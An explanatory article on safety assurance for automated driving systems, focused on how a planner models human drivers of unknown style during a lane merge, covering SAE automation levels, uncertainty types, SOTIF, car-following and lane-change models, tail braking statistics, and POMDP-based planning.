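# Safety assurance for automated driving: planning around human drivers whose style is unknown

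## Driving without a human fallback, and why other drivers are uncertain

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within a set of conditions called the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD specifies the roads, weather, speeds and traffic the system is designed for. Within its ODD, an ADS shares the road with human drivers, who brake, yield and merge in very different ways. Its planner, the software that chooses what the vehicle does next, must handle these differences, and in the more advanced systems no human is ready to correct a bad choice.

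### Who takes over when the system cannot go on

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), mostly cited as J3016, sets out the usual scale for how advanced a driving automation system is. Its six levels depend on who drives and who takes over when the system reaches its limits.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who takes over at its limits |
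|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human, with help in steering or speed | Human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System steers and sets speed; human watches throughout | Human |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | Human, on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | System, within its ODD | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, wherever a competent driver could drive | System |

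A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car may run at level 4 on one road and level 2 on another. SAE reserves the term ADS for levels 3 to 5.

At level 3 the human may look away from the road, but the system can ask them to take over. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), puts the usual warning at a few seconds. At level 4 there may be no one to warn, so the system has to detect its own limits and bring the vehicle to a safe state unaided. The research service also reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW, which both had approval for level 3 systems, announced early in 2026 that they were dropping them, citing high costs and weak demand.

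SAE calls the safe state the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the vehicle seeks when it cannot safely continue. People disagree about which stops qualify. Stopping on a wide shoulder with the hazard lights flashing clearly does. Stopping in a live traffic lane is harder to classify, and a post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) works through three cases. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no system could do better than stop where it is. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that would have shown a clear path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may also be the best this ADS can do, but an ADS with working sensors would have reached the shoulder. The post counts this last stop as a failure, arguing that otherwise any system able to stop at all would qualify as level 4 by definition.

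German writers have long used *hochautomatisiert*, "highly automated", for SAE level 3, although SAE's own "high" automation is level 4. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2018) did so, and a project page at TUM, the Technical University of Munich, still does in English. The road traffic act's phrase "highly or fully automated" also covers only SAE level 3. In January 2026 the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) proposed replacing it with "automated" because the old wording no longer matched international standards. The Bundestag passed the resulting law in March, and the upper house consented on 8 May, according to the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026).

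Removing the human fallback affects ordinary driving as well as emergencies. The TUM researchers point out that designers can now determine the vehicle's entire behaviour and are therefore responsible for every situation it gets into. One such situation is when another driver refuses to make room, and stopping is a poor general response.

### From sensors to steering

In this hypothetical example, an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in a lane that ends some way ahead. Engineers call the car whose planner is under discussion the ego vehicle. A human driver is approaching from behind in the next lane at 28 m/s, with 30 m between the ego's rear bumper and the front of the human's car. The ego has to merge, and the opening is ahead of that driver. We assume a 20% chance that the driver will not yield, which could mean anything from holding speed to accelerating to close the gap.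 These numbers, and those added below, are invented.

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a survey by Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), describes the chain of processing inside the ego. Perception comes first, turning camera images and lidar returns (distances measured by laser) into a list of objects. For each object, the detector outputs a box, a class such as "car" or "motorcycle", and a likelihood that the object exists. A tracker then links the boxes over time into a history of positions and speeds, and a map supplies the lanes. In the merge, the result is one car in the next lane, 30 m back, that has held a steady 28 m/s for the last three seconds.

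The predictor uses that history to forecast how the car will move over the next several seconds, usually as several possible paths, each with a probability. It needs several because a single path tends to average over what people might do. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that may turn right or go straight, for which the average path lies halfway between. In the merge, the average of a driver who eases off and one who speeds up is a driver who holds 28 m/s, which may be something neither would do.

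The behaviour planner then decides, over a span of seconds, whether to yield, merge, overtake or wait, and what path to follow. It sends a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds, to the controller, which turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Each handover can lose information. Wang and colleagues note that most predictors receive a plain list of detected objects, after a threshold has removed the uncertainty about whether each one exists. They also describe a method that passed the uncertainty of an online map to the predictor and improved prediction accuracy by up to 15%. Other developers avoid the handovers by training a single network to go from sensor data straight to a driving plan. One objection in the survey is that the purest versions produce no explicit forecast, so engineers have little to inspect when the vehicle behaves oddly.

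The chain is also a loop, because the other driver responds to the ego's indicator and its drift towards the line. The 20% in the example is therefore the chance that the other driver does not yield *given that the ego starts to merge*. A predictor that ignores the ego's plan estimates a slightly different probability.

### What the planner cannot see in another driver

Three seconds of steady driving at 28 m/s leave much uncertain about a driver, including the driver's style and present intention. Style means lasting habits, such as preferred gap, speed, braking and readiness to yield, which researchers try to capture in formal driver models. Intention is separate from style, so a driver who normally lets people in may be accelerating towards an exit just beyond the merge and will not let anyone in this time.

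A driver who usually makes room for others, and intends to now, may still fail to while looking at a phone. Wang and colleagues classify this as "motion uncertainty", the variation in how a person carries out a movement once the goal is fixed, and list distractions and momentary deviations among its causes.

Sensors also miss things or get them wrong, which adds uncertainty unrelated to what the driver is thinking. Suppose the tracker estimates the car's speed at 28 m/s when it is really 29. The error is under 4%, but the closing speed is 4 m/s instead of 3, and if neither car changes speed, the time until they collide falls from 10 seconds to 7.5. A van that blocks the sensors' view of the car for a second adds even more uncertainty.

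The remedy depends on the source of the uncertainty. Watching a driver for longer gives some information about their style, and a better sensor reduces the speed error. Neither helps much if the driver glances at a phone half a second after the ego vehicle has committed to a maneuver.

Researchers also classify this uncertainty by whether learning could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data one collects. In the merge, even a perfect record of how thousands of similar drivers behaved at this spot would not be enough to predict with certainty whether this one yields today. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more or better data could reduce. Wang and colleagues give the example of a construction site whose layout never appeared in the training data. They add two causes that more data of the same kind would not fix: inputs that leave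 out something important, such as the weather, and a model too small to learn the pattern.

The same predicted probability can contain different amounts of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) splits a forecast's total variance into the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. A common way to estimate the two parts is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. In the merge, a 20% chance that the other driver does not yield has a variance of 0.16, because a yes-or-no event with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). If every model predicts 20%, all 0.16 is estimated to be aleatoric. If half the models predict zero and the other half 40%, the average is still 20% and the total variance is still 0.16, but the average variance within the models is 0.12, and the remaining 0.04 is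 the epistemic part, which comes from their disagreement. A planner that receives only "20%" cannot distinguish these cases, although in the second one the models have not learned enough about this kind of driver or this kind of road.

Researchers differ on how to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, attributes aleatoric uncertainty mainly to the sensors' noise, limited range and low resolution, while Wang and colleagues stress human choice. Driving style is also hard to classify. It is more or less fixed for any one driver, and Wang and colleagues treat watching that driver over time as a way to reduce epistemic uncertainty. But when a planner has only three seconds of observation, style behaves much like random variation.

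### The cost of boldness and the cost of timidity

According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the ego vehicle can merge safely under a "progress" policy, in which it goes ahead, only if it can accelerate to reach the conflict point before the arriving vehicle does. The vehicle in front must also be far enough away for the ego to brake safely behind it. Whether the ego reaches the conflict point first depends on what the arriving driver does in the meantime.

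Suppose the lane change takes 4 seconds and a lorry ahead keeps the ego at 25 m/s. If the human driver holds 28 m/s, the gap will have shrunk to 18 m when the ego finishes the lane change, and the cars would touch six seconds later. That is unpleasant, but light braking is enough to prevent a collision. If the driver instead accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the gap will be 6 m and closing at 9 m/s. The cars would then touch in about two thirds of a second, which is less time than most people need to react. A planner that always merges will meet about twenty non-yielding drivers in every hundred attempts, and although most of those encounters will end in irritation, a few could end in a crash.

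A planner that always waits avoids them all but misses eighty openings it could have taken. Such caution also reduces traffic flow. *SEIDM* (2026) examines the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for following the car ahead, and finds that cars using it typically accelerate at less than 0.25 m/s² even when a collision is more than 10 seconds off. The gaps between cars grow needlessly long, so the road carries less traffic. The paper proposes a replacement for the formula, which is a reason to emphasize this fault, and car-following is an easier task than merging. Still, a planner that leaves usable gaps empty when merging reduces flow in the same way.

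Waiting can also be dangerous, because slowing down can make the next merge much worse than the one the ego declined. Suppose the ego slows from 25 m/s to 15 m/s while it looks for a better opening, then pulls out 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 28 m/s. The closing speed is now 13 m/s. If the other driver takes a second to react and the ego does not speed up, the driver has 17 m left and must brake hard, at about 5 m/s². If the ego had stayed at 25 m/s, the driver would have needed to brake at less than 0.2 m/s².

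Caution also need not stay constant through the manoeuvre, and pulling out cautiously but then staying slow is a mistake. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which describes a system that lets a passenger adjust the car's driving in plain words, reports a trade-off between interacting conservatively at the beginning and accelerating assertively once there is a safe gap.

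### When nothing is broken

If the merge ends in a collision, the cause could be a component fault, such as a dead radar or a stuck brake actuator, or the planner could have misjudged the driver even though every part worked as designed. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers the second kind of failure. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from the limits of a system that is working as designed.

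ISO distinguishes shortcomings in the specification from shortcomings in the system's performance, and the merge example can illustrate both. Suppose the specification allows a merge whenever the time to collision, calculated from current speeds, exceeds six seconds. In the example it starts at ten seconds, so the ego merges as specified, and the other driver accelerates. The specification falls short because it doesn't account for people changing speed. The shortcoming is in performance if the specification is sound but the predictor puts the chance of the driver not yielding at 5% when the true figure is 20%. A hardware check would find nothing wrong in either case.

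Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain how the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The driver who speeds up to shut a gap is a known hazard, so engineers can design and test for it. Finding the hazards nobody has listed is harder. Volvo discovered one in 2017, when it took a system trained on large animals such as deer and elk to Australia and the system could not handle kangaroos. Simon Burton, a safety director at Bosch, tells that story in the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*. He says the greatest barrier to safe automated driving is arguably a problem of this kind, getting the system to interpret its surroundings correctly and decide well, even on hardware that never fails.

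That is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but there are good reasons to share it for planning around human drivers. Component faults are rare, and engineers know how to make them rarer, for example by fitting a second radar. But a second copy of the same planner would make the same mistake about the same driver. Drivers who do not yield are also more common than component faults. In the example, the vehicle meets such a driver in one merge out of five, even when all its parts are working.

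When developers cannot master a hazard, Burton proposes narrowing the ODD until they can make a convincing safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This works for snow and would work for kangaroos, but it helps much less with human drivers, who are on nearly every public road where an ADS would be useful.

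## How driving styles are measured and modelled

To plan around human drivers, an ADS needs a way to describe driving style. *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines style as a habitual way of operating a vehicle that distinguishes a driver or group of drivers from others. *DISC* (2025), which describes a dataset of simulated crashes, distinguishes style, meaning what drivers habitually do, from skill, meaning how well they can control a car and handle complex traffic. A driver with the skill to enter a short gap may still habitually wait for a longer one.

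### Asking drivers and watching them

Psychologists measure style with questionnaires. In the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, people respond to statements such as "I enjoy the excitement of dangerous driving". *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) describes a 44-item version that covers four styles: patient and careful, angry and hostile, reckless and careless, and anxious. The accuracy of self-ratings depends on how well people know themselves. For *100 Drivers, 2200 km* (2024), a dataset recorded on real roads, the drivers and an expert separately rated the drivers' aggressiveness on a five-level scale.

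A planner can't give nearby drivers a questionnaire, so it needs measures of style that its sensors can detect. Some of these measures come from cars fitted with recording equipment, which can record one person's driving for months in many kinds of traffic. In euroFOT, a European project that ended in 2012, about 1,200 drivers recorded more than 35 million kilometres. But drivers in these cars know they are being recorded and may not represent drivers in general, as Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) point out in *The highD Dataset*.

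The highD dataset comes from video filmed by a drone hovering beside German motorways near Cologne, too high for most drivers to notice. A neural network was used to pick out every vehicle in the video. The dataset contains 110,000 vehicles and 45,000 km of driving from six sites, with an average position error under 3 cm. Researchers use it widely, including in several of the studies below.

The drone's view, however, covers only about 420 m of road, and the median vehicle crosses it in 13.6 seconds. highD therefore shows how driving varies between people, but cannot separate a person's habits from their mood that day. The team also flew only in daylight, in sunny and windless weather.

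### How much drivers differ, and from whom

Following distance is the most studied part of driving style. Researchers usually express it as a time gap, the distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put 63 people in a driving simulator. They estimated the gap at which each of the 56 drivers with usable stretches of close following would settle at 26.3 m/s. Excluding the shortest and longest tenths, the gaps ranged from 1.0 to 2.4 seconds, or about 26 to 63 metres. The spread is more informative than the exact values because most participants were under 30 and all wore virtual-reality headsets, which tend to distort distance.

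The share of this variation that comes from the driver is harder to determine. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, analysed data from 11 people who each followed a lead car through the same speed programme up to 12 times. After allowing for the situation, differences between drivers accounted for 75% of the remaining variation, and differences between one driver's runs for 25%. In the simulator, where the traffic varied, differences between drivers accounted for only 16% of the variation in desired gap. Differences between separate drives by the same person accounted for 29%, and differences between episodes within a drive for 55%.

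The two results are compatible. Some of the simulator episodes lasted only 15 seconds, and part of the 55% is error in estimating a gap from so little driving. When Chen and colleagues averaged the gap over a whole eight-minute drive, stable differences between drivers explained about 60% of the variation. These differences in style show over minutes of driving, but the planner in the merge has only three seconds.

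Even a perfectly consistent driver would not keep the same time gap at all speeds. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* that the longest gaps people leave grow slowly with speed up to a certain speed and much more steeply above it.

Reaction times depend on the situation too. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) reports mean brake reaction times from 0.73 to 1.62 seconds, with a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds around each mean. In *Are you sure?* (2024), a study of left turns across oncoming traffic, drivers took longer to decide when the oncoming car was further away.

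Hard braking is rare in every recording. In the highD motorway data, Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2019, *Highway traffic data*) found that 0.9% of vehicles braked harder than 1.5 m/s² while in view, and 15 of 110,381 exceeded 4 m/s². City drivers brake more. *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026) examined 1,219 sustained slowdowns and found a median peak deceleration of 1.19 m/s², with 7.9% reaching 2.5 m/s². The city percentage is a share of slowdowns rather than vehicles, so comparing it with the highD figures overstates the contrast.

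Comparisons between regions are harder to interpret. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) compared time headways in five datasets and found that no two had the same distribution, not even highD and exiD, which both cover motorway driving. *FollowNet* (2023) found time gaps clustered around one second in highD and much longer ones in a dataset from the company Lyft. But Lyft's recordings include automated vehicles and interrupted traffic, so the difference does not reflect local driving culture alone. Whatever the cause, developers who fit a driver model in one place need to check it in the next.

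### A formula for following another car

Most planners and simulators need style in the form of an equation. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, gives a driver's acceleration as

acceleration = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*s*∗/*s*)²]

where *v* is the driver's speed, *v*₀ the speed they would choose on an empty road, *a* their maximum acceleration and *s* the distance to the car ahead. The exponent *δ*, usually 4, sets how sharply acceleration fades as the driver nears *v*₀. The last term compares the actual gap *s* with a desired gap *s*∗:

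*s*∗ = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *s*₀ is the gap the driver leaves when stationary, *T* is the desired time gap, Δ*v* is the closing speed (the driver's speed minus that of the car ahead), and *b* is the braking the driver finds comfortable. The final term adds room when the driver is catching up, and adds more for someone who dislikes braking hard.

*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) lists typical values for three drivers. The last row of the table applies them to the merge, when the ego has just moved in at 25 m/s, 30 m ahead of a human driver doing 28 m/s.

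| | Aggressive | Normal | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed *v*₀ (m/s) | 38.9 | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| Desired time gap *T* (s) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Standstill gap *s*₀ (m) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum acceleration *a* (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Comfortable braking *b* (m/s²) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Desired gap *s*∗ in the merge (m) | 45 | 69 | 107 |

For the aggressive driver, the sum is 0 + 28 × 1.0 + 28 × 3/(2√6), or 28 + 17 = 45 m. For the timid driver it is 4 + 56 + 47 = 107 m, so the timid driver wants more than twice as much room in the same situation.

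Both drivers have only 30 m, so the formula makes the aggressive one brake at 3.1 m/s² and the timid one at 10.2 m/s². The timid driver's braking exceeds the 8 m/s² that Sunberg and colleagues set as the physical limit. Neither figure is realistic, because braking at less than 0.2 m/s² is enough to prevent a collision. Real drivers seem to know that gentle braking is enough. In the 850 cut-ins in highD, the most common time gap as the other car moved in was about one second, almost the same as in the merge, yet hardly any driver in the dataset braked harder than 1.5 m/s². The IDM describes steady following much better than the first seconds after a cut-in.

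The IDM also cannot represent a driver who refuses to yield. The equation does not include the ego until it enters the lane, and an aggressive driver with a clear road ahead accelerates at about 1.5 m/s². Once the ego is in the lane, the same driver brakes. A planner built on the IDM therefore has to model separately a driver's choice to close the gap after seeing the indicator. Reaction time also has to be added, since the basic formula responds instantly. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes models with fixed, varying or randomly drawn delays.

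Fitted parameters also do not translate neatly into traits. At motorway speeds, a longer standstill gap and a longer time gap have almost the same effect, so they are hard to tell apart in the data. When Chen and colleagues repeated their fit with different but reasonable methods, the estimate of *b* for the same drivers moved between 0.7 and 5.4 m/s², a wider range than the table's whole scale from timid to aggressive. Giving each driver a personal *T* reduced the normalised error on unseen episodes only slightly, from 0.352 to 0.339.

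### A rule for changing lanes

The IDM covers speed but not lane changes. Researchers often pair it with MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change", which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007. A driver following MOBIL first checks that the car behind in the new lane would not have to brake harder than a safe limit. The driver then changes lanes if

own gain + *p* × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

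Each gain is the acceleration a driver would have after the lane change minus the acceleration without it, usually calculated with the IDM. The politeness factor *p* runs from 0, for a driver who ignores everyone else, to 1, for a driver who counts other people's gains and losses as much as their own.

Suppose a lane change would raise a driver's acceleration by 1.0 m/s², lower the new follower's by 0.9 m/s² and leave the old follower's unchanged. In Sunberg and colleagues' table, the aggressive driver has *p* = 0 and a threshold of 0, so this driver ignores the new follower's loss and changes lanes. The timid driver has *p* = 1 and a threshold of 0.2 m/s², and stays in lane because subtracting the new follower's full loss leaves a gain of 0.1 m/s², which is below the threshold.

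The politeness factor in MOBIL describes how much a driver changing lanes weighs the effect on the cars behind. It does not measure whether a driver will slow down to let someone in ahead, which the ego vehicle needs to know in the merge.

### Classes, parameters and hidden variables

The simplest way to represent style is with a few named classes. Qiu and colleagues took 307 lane changes from NGSIM, an American dataset filmed from tall buildings in 2005 and 2006, and calculated the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each vehicle's speed and acceleration. They then used k-means clustering to sort the vehicles into three groups, which they called aggressive, normal and conservative, and trained a small neural network to assign new vehicles to a group.

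Three labels are easy to understand and quick to estimate, but they treat everyone within a group as identical. These particular labels are based on six measurements, none of which is the gap between vehicles, and they may reflect traffic as well as temperament. For example, a driver stuck in a slow queue has a low average and maximum speed, and can look conservative for that reason alone.

Continuous parameters, such as those of the IDM and MOBIL, preserve the differences between drivers in the same group, but the modeller must also decide how the parameters are correlated. People who like to drive fast may or may not also follow closely. Sunberg and colleagues simulated three populations with the same range for each parameter. In one, the parameters were independent, so a driver could combine a very high desired speed with a very long time gap. In another, a single "aggressiveness" number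 determined all of them. In the third, the parameters had a correlation of 0.75.

How a model correlates driver traits matters because speed is easy to observe, whereas a driver's response to a merging car is visible only once somebody merges. If the two are correlated, a planner can use speed to predict the response beforehand. Planning with an estimate of each driver's style helped most in populations where the two were correlated. Sunberg and colleagues call perfect correlation "rather unrealistic" and say that research is needed on how the traits are correlated in real drivers. A model that draws each parameter independently leaves out any correlation, while one with a single scale of aggressiveness may overstate it.

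Instead of using traits chosen in advance, a model can learn hidden variables that best explain the recorded driving. *MetaFollower* (2024) describes one such approach, in which all drivers share a set of hidden states and each has a personal profile. This can capture combinations of traits that nobody has named. However, the variables have no predefined meaning, so an engineer can check a desired gap of 1.0 second against a recording but cannot do the same for a hidden variable with a value of 0.7. If the training clips are as short as highD's, the variable may also describe the surrounding traffic more than the driver.

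All three representations lose more information if they treat the driver as constant, because people change from moment to moment. Zhou and colleagues compared the accelerations in their repeated runs with those the IDM predicted. The correlation between the leftover differences and those five seconds later was 0.57, compared with 0.22 for a model that adds fresh random noise at each instant. Someone who brakes more than the model predicts tends to still be doing so five seconds later, and the ego's lane change takes less time than that.

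Some models therefore let the driver switch between modes. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) uses two modes, one for low task difficulty and one for high, with fixed rates of switching between them. The controller cannot observe the mode directly, so it works from an imperfect estimate. The model was designed for the driver of the assisted car, about whom the system has plenty of data. A planner would have to infer both the style and the current mode of a stranger in the next lane from the same few seconds of observation.

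### Why averages and bell curves miss hard braking

Fifteen hard-braking vehicles among 110,381 barely change an average, so a model can match average behaviour and still leave them out. Adding random noise to the model should help, but a common fitting method, which runs the model many times and minimises the average squared error of the runs, removes the noise. The expected error is the sum of the squared difference between the model's mean and the true mean, the variance of the model, and the variance of real driving. The modeller controls only the first two terms, and the total is smallest when the model's variance is zero.

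Zhou and colleagues show that this happens in practice. After such a fit, a band that should have contained 90% of the observed following distances contained 0.1%. When they then used a score that favours models with more spread when the data really vary, the figure rose to 42%, still less than half of the intended 90%.

The shape of the noise is a separate problem. Modellers often choose a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Ordinary driving supplies nearly all the data, so it determines the width of the curve, and therefore how rare extreme actions are in the model. Kruber and colleagues fitted highD's accelerations with a logistic curve, which has fatter tails than a bell curve. Even so, their curve gives only about a 1 in 37,000 chance that even one of the dataset's 40 million or so measurements would show braking beyond 4 m/s², yet fifteen vehicles braked that hard.

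*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares how often extreme deviations from predicted acceleration occur in American, European and Chinese data with how often a bell curve implies they should. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration, then counted how often the real value fell more than five standard deviations from the predicted mean. On average, this happened about 70,000 times as often as a bell curve implies. Some of the excess may come from the network misjudging the standard deviation, but only a very large error could explain all of it.

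They propose a curve that declines much more slowly, in which the probability of a deviation larger than *σ* is (1 + *σ*/*A*)^(1/*k*), with *A* positive and *k* negative. It fits the tails far better, but the fitted values vary from place to place. Among highD's six sites, all around Cologne, the fitted share of five-standard-deviation events is about 0.5% at one site and 3% at another.

Another approach estimates the extremes directly, without assuming any shape for the distribution. Tee, De Candido and colleagues (2023) tried this on highD in *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions*. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls, so the 0.001 quantile of acceleration marks the hardest one in a thousand braking actions. Quantile regression estimates a quantile by penalising errors unequally. For the 0.99 quantile, a prediction 1 m/s² too low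 receives a penalty of 0.99, and one 1 m/s² too high receives a penalty of 0.01. The average penalty is lowest when 99% of outcomes lie below the prediction.

One study trained a separate neural network for each quantile to predict a following driver's next acceleration from the gap, both vehicles' speeds and the time to collision. At the 0.001 quantile, the penalty for prediction errors was 30% lower than for a Gaussian model. At the median, the two penalties were within 2%, so a comparison of typical behaviour would have shown almost no advantage.

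Tee and colleagues also tested normalizing flows, which learn to transform simple random numbers into realistic actions, so one model describes the whole distribution. The best version, trained to minimize the same kind of penalty, was slightly more accurate than quantile regression at the median. At the 0.001 quantile, however, its penalty was 60% higher than the Gaussian's, and a simpler version's was more than five times the Gaussian's. They suggest that this happened because the training procedure picks quantile levels at random and so rarely picks the extreme ones.

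Quantile regression has its own limits. Tee and colleagues concentrate on levels around 99% because highD contains too few extreme events to go much further, but safety assurance must account for far rarer ones. Their predictions also cover only a single time step. When they simulated a driver who acts at the 99th percentile at every step, the result looked like plausible tailgating, but a driver who repeatedly takes one-in-a-hundred actions is much rarer than one in a hundred. How much rarer depends on how strongly each action is linked to the previous one, and they had no formula for that.

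## Estimating another driver's style on the road and planning with the estimate

The ego vehicle cannot determine the style of a driver in the next lane from three seconds of observation, but it still has to decide how to act. It can act on probabilities for the driver's possible styles and revise them as the driver responds. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of a series of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden.

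### The merge as a decision problem

A POMDP has seven parts. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets them out for motorway lane changes, and the table lists them for the merge.

| Part | In the merge |
|---|---|
| States | Position and speed of each car, plus the other driver's hidden style |
| Actions | Hold speed, speed up, slow down, start the lane change, stay in lane |
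| Transition model | Probability of each next state, given the present state and the ego's action |
| Reward | Credit for completing the merge, penalty if anyone has to brake hard |
| Observations | Measured positions and speeds, but not style |
| Observation model | Probability of each measurement, given the true state |
| Discount factor | A number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less |

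A driver model such as the IDM supplies the transition model. If style were visible, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and the best action would depend only on the present state. Because style is hidden, the planner works from its belief, meaning its current probabilities over what it cannot observe. It looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief, with the highest expected total reward:

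*V*(*b*) = expected value of *R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …

Here *b* is the present belief, *R*₀, *R*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and *γ* is the discount factor. The belief will change as observations arrive, so the value of an action includes the value of the information it reveals. Computer scientists have shown that solving POMDPs exactly is so hard in general that an efficient method for large ones probably doesn't exist, so practical planners use approximate solutions.

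### Revising the belief

Suppose the ego switches on its indicator and drifts towards the line, and the other driver does not slow in the first second. A driver who will not yield behaves this way with probability 0.9. A driver who will yield does so with probability 0.3, because people take time to react. The prior probability of not yielding is 0.2, and Bayes' rule gives

P(not yielding, given no slowing) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

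After one second of observation, the probability of a refusal has more than doubled. If the driver had slowed, the probability would have fallen to 0.02/0.58, or about 0.03.

Another second without slowing would raise the estimate from 0.43 to 0.69 if the two seconds were independent evidence. But Zhou and colleagues found that a driver's departures from a model tend to last for several seconds, so the new observation partly repeats the old one. A planner that ignores this becomes confident too quickly.

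The likelihoods also depend on the ego's behaviour. If the ego had stayed in the middle of its lane with the indicator off, neither kind of driver would have had a reason to slow. The two likelihoods would have been about the same, so the belief would have stayed near 0.2 however long the ego watched.

Two types of driver keep the arithmetic short, but style in the IDM and MOBIL has eight parameters, each with a continuous range. Bayes' rule then involves an integral with no exact formula, and planners commonly approximate it with a particle filter. Each particle is one complete guess at a driver's parameters. Sunberg and Kochenderfer use 5,000 of them per car and repeat three steps every 0.75 seconds:

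1. Run the driver model forward one step for each particle, with some random noise, to predict the car's speed and lane.
2. Give each particle a weight according to how close its prediction came to what the car did.
3. Draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones die out.

In the earlier version by Sunberg and colleagues, a particle's weight follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If the car is travelling at 28 m/s, a particle that predicted 27.5 m/s gets a weight of 0.61 and one that predicted 26.5 m/s gets 0.01. After a few rounds, nearly all the particles can be copies of a handful, so the filter adds small random changes to a tenth of them.

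### Searching a tree of futures

With a belief in hand, the planner compares actions by simulating what might follow. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose layers alternate between the ego's actions and their possible outcomes. Each simulation draws one particle from the belief, treats it as the truth, and works down the tree, choosing at each point the action with the highest

average reward so far + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

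where *N* is the number of simulations that have reached this point, *n* the number that then tried this action, and *c* a constant. The second term is large for actions the search has seldom tried, so none is written off after one unlucky run. When the simulation ends, its reward updates the averages along its path.

Speeds and positions vary continuously, so every simulation could produce a new outcome and the tree would never get deep. The search therefore limits the number of outcomes under each action. With Sunberg and Kochenderfer's settings, an action tried 1,000 times has about nine outcomes. Their planner, POMCPOW, also keeps a small set of weighted particles at each point in the tree, so it can represent how the belief would change along the way. It runs 1,000 simulations of up to 30 seconds each, carries out only the first action, and plans again after the next observation.

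A small calculation shows what this adds in the merge. Suppose merging ahead of a yielding driver is worth 1, merging ahead of a non-yielding one is worth −10, and staying in lane is worth 0. Committing at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so a planner that had to choose now would stay in lane. But the ego can start the manoeuvre, watch for a second, and finish only if the driver slows. The probability that the driver is yielding and slows in that second is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the probability that the driver is non-yielding and slows is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The plan is therefore worth 0.56 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.36, which is better than either alternative, provided that the ego can withdraw after that second and that starting the manoeuvre reduces the value by less than 0.36.

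### What the estimate is worth in simulation

Sunberg and colleagues asked in 2017 how much a planner could gain from knowing every driver's style. In their simulations, a car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway as quickly as possible. The baseline planner treated every driver as "normal", and an omniscient planner was given each driver's true parameters. Two others estimated the parameters. One used only the most likely particle, and the other, a POMDP planner, used the whole belief. The researchers ran 500 simulations at each of several trade-offs between speed and safety, and counted braking above 4 m/s² by any vehicle as hard.

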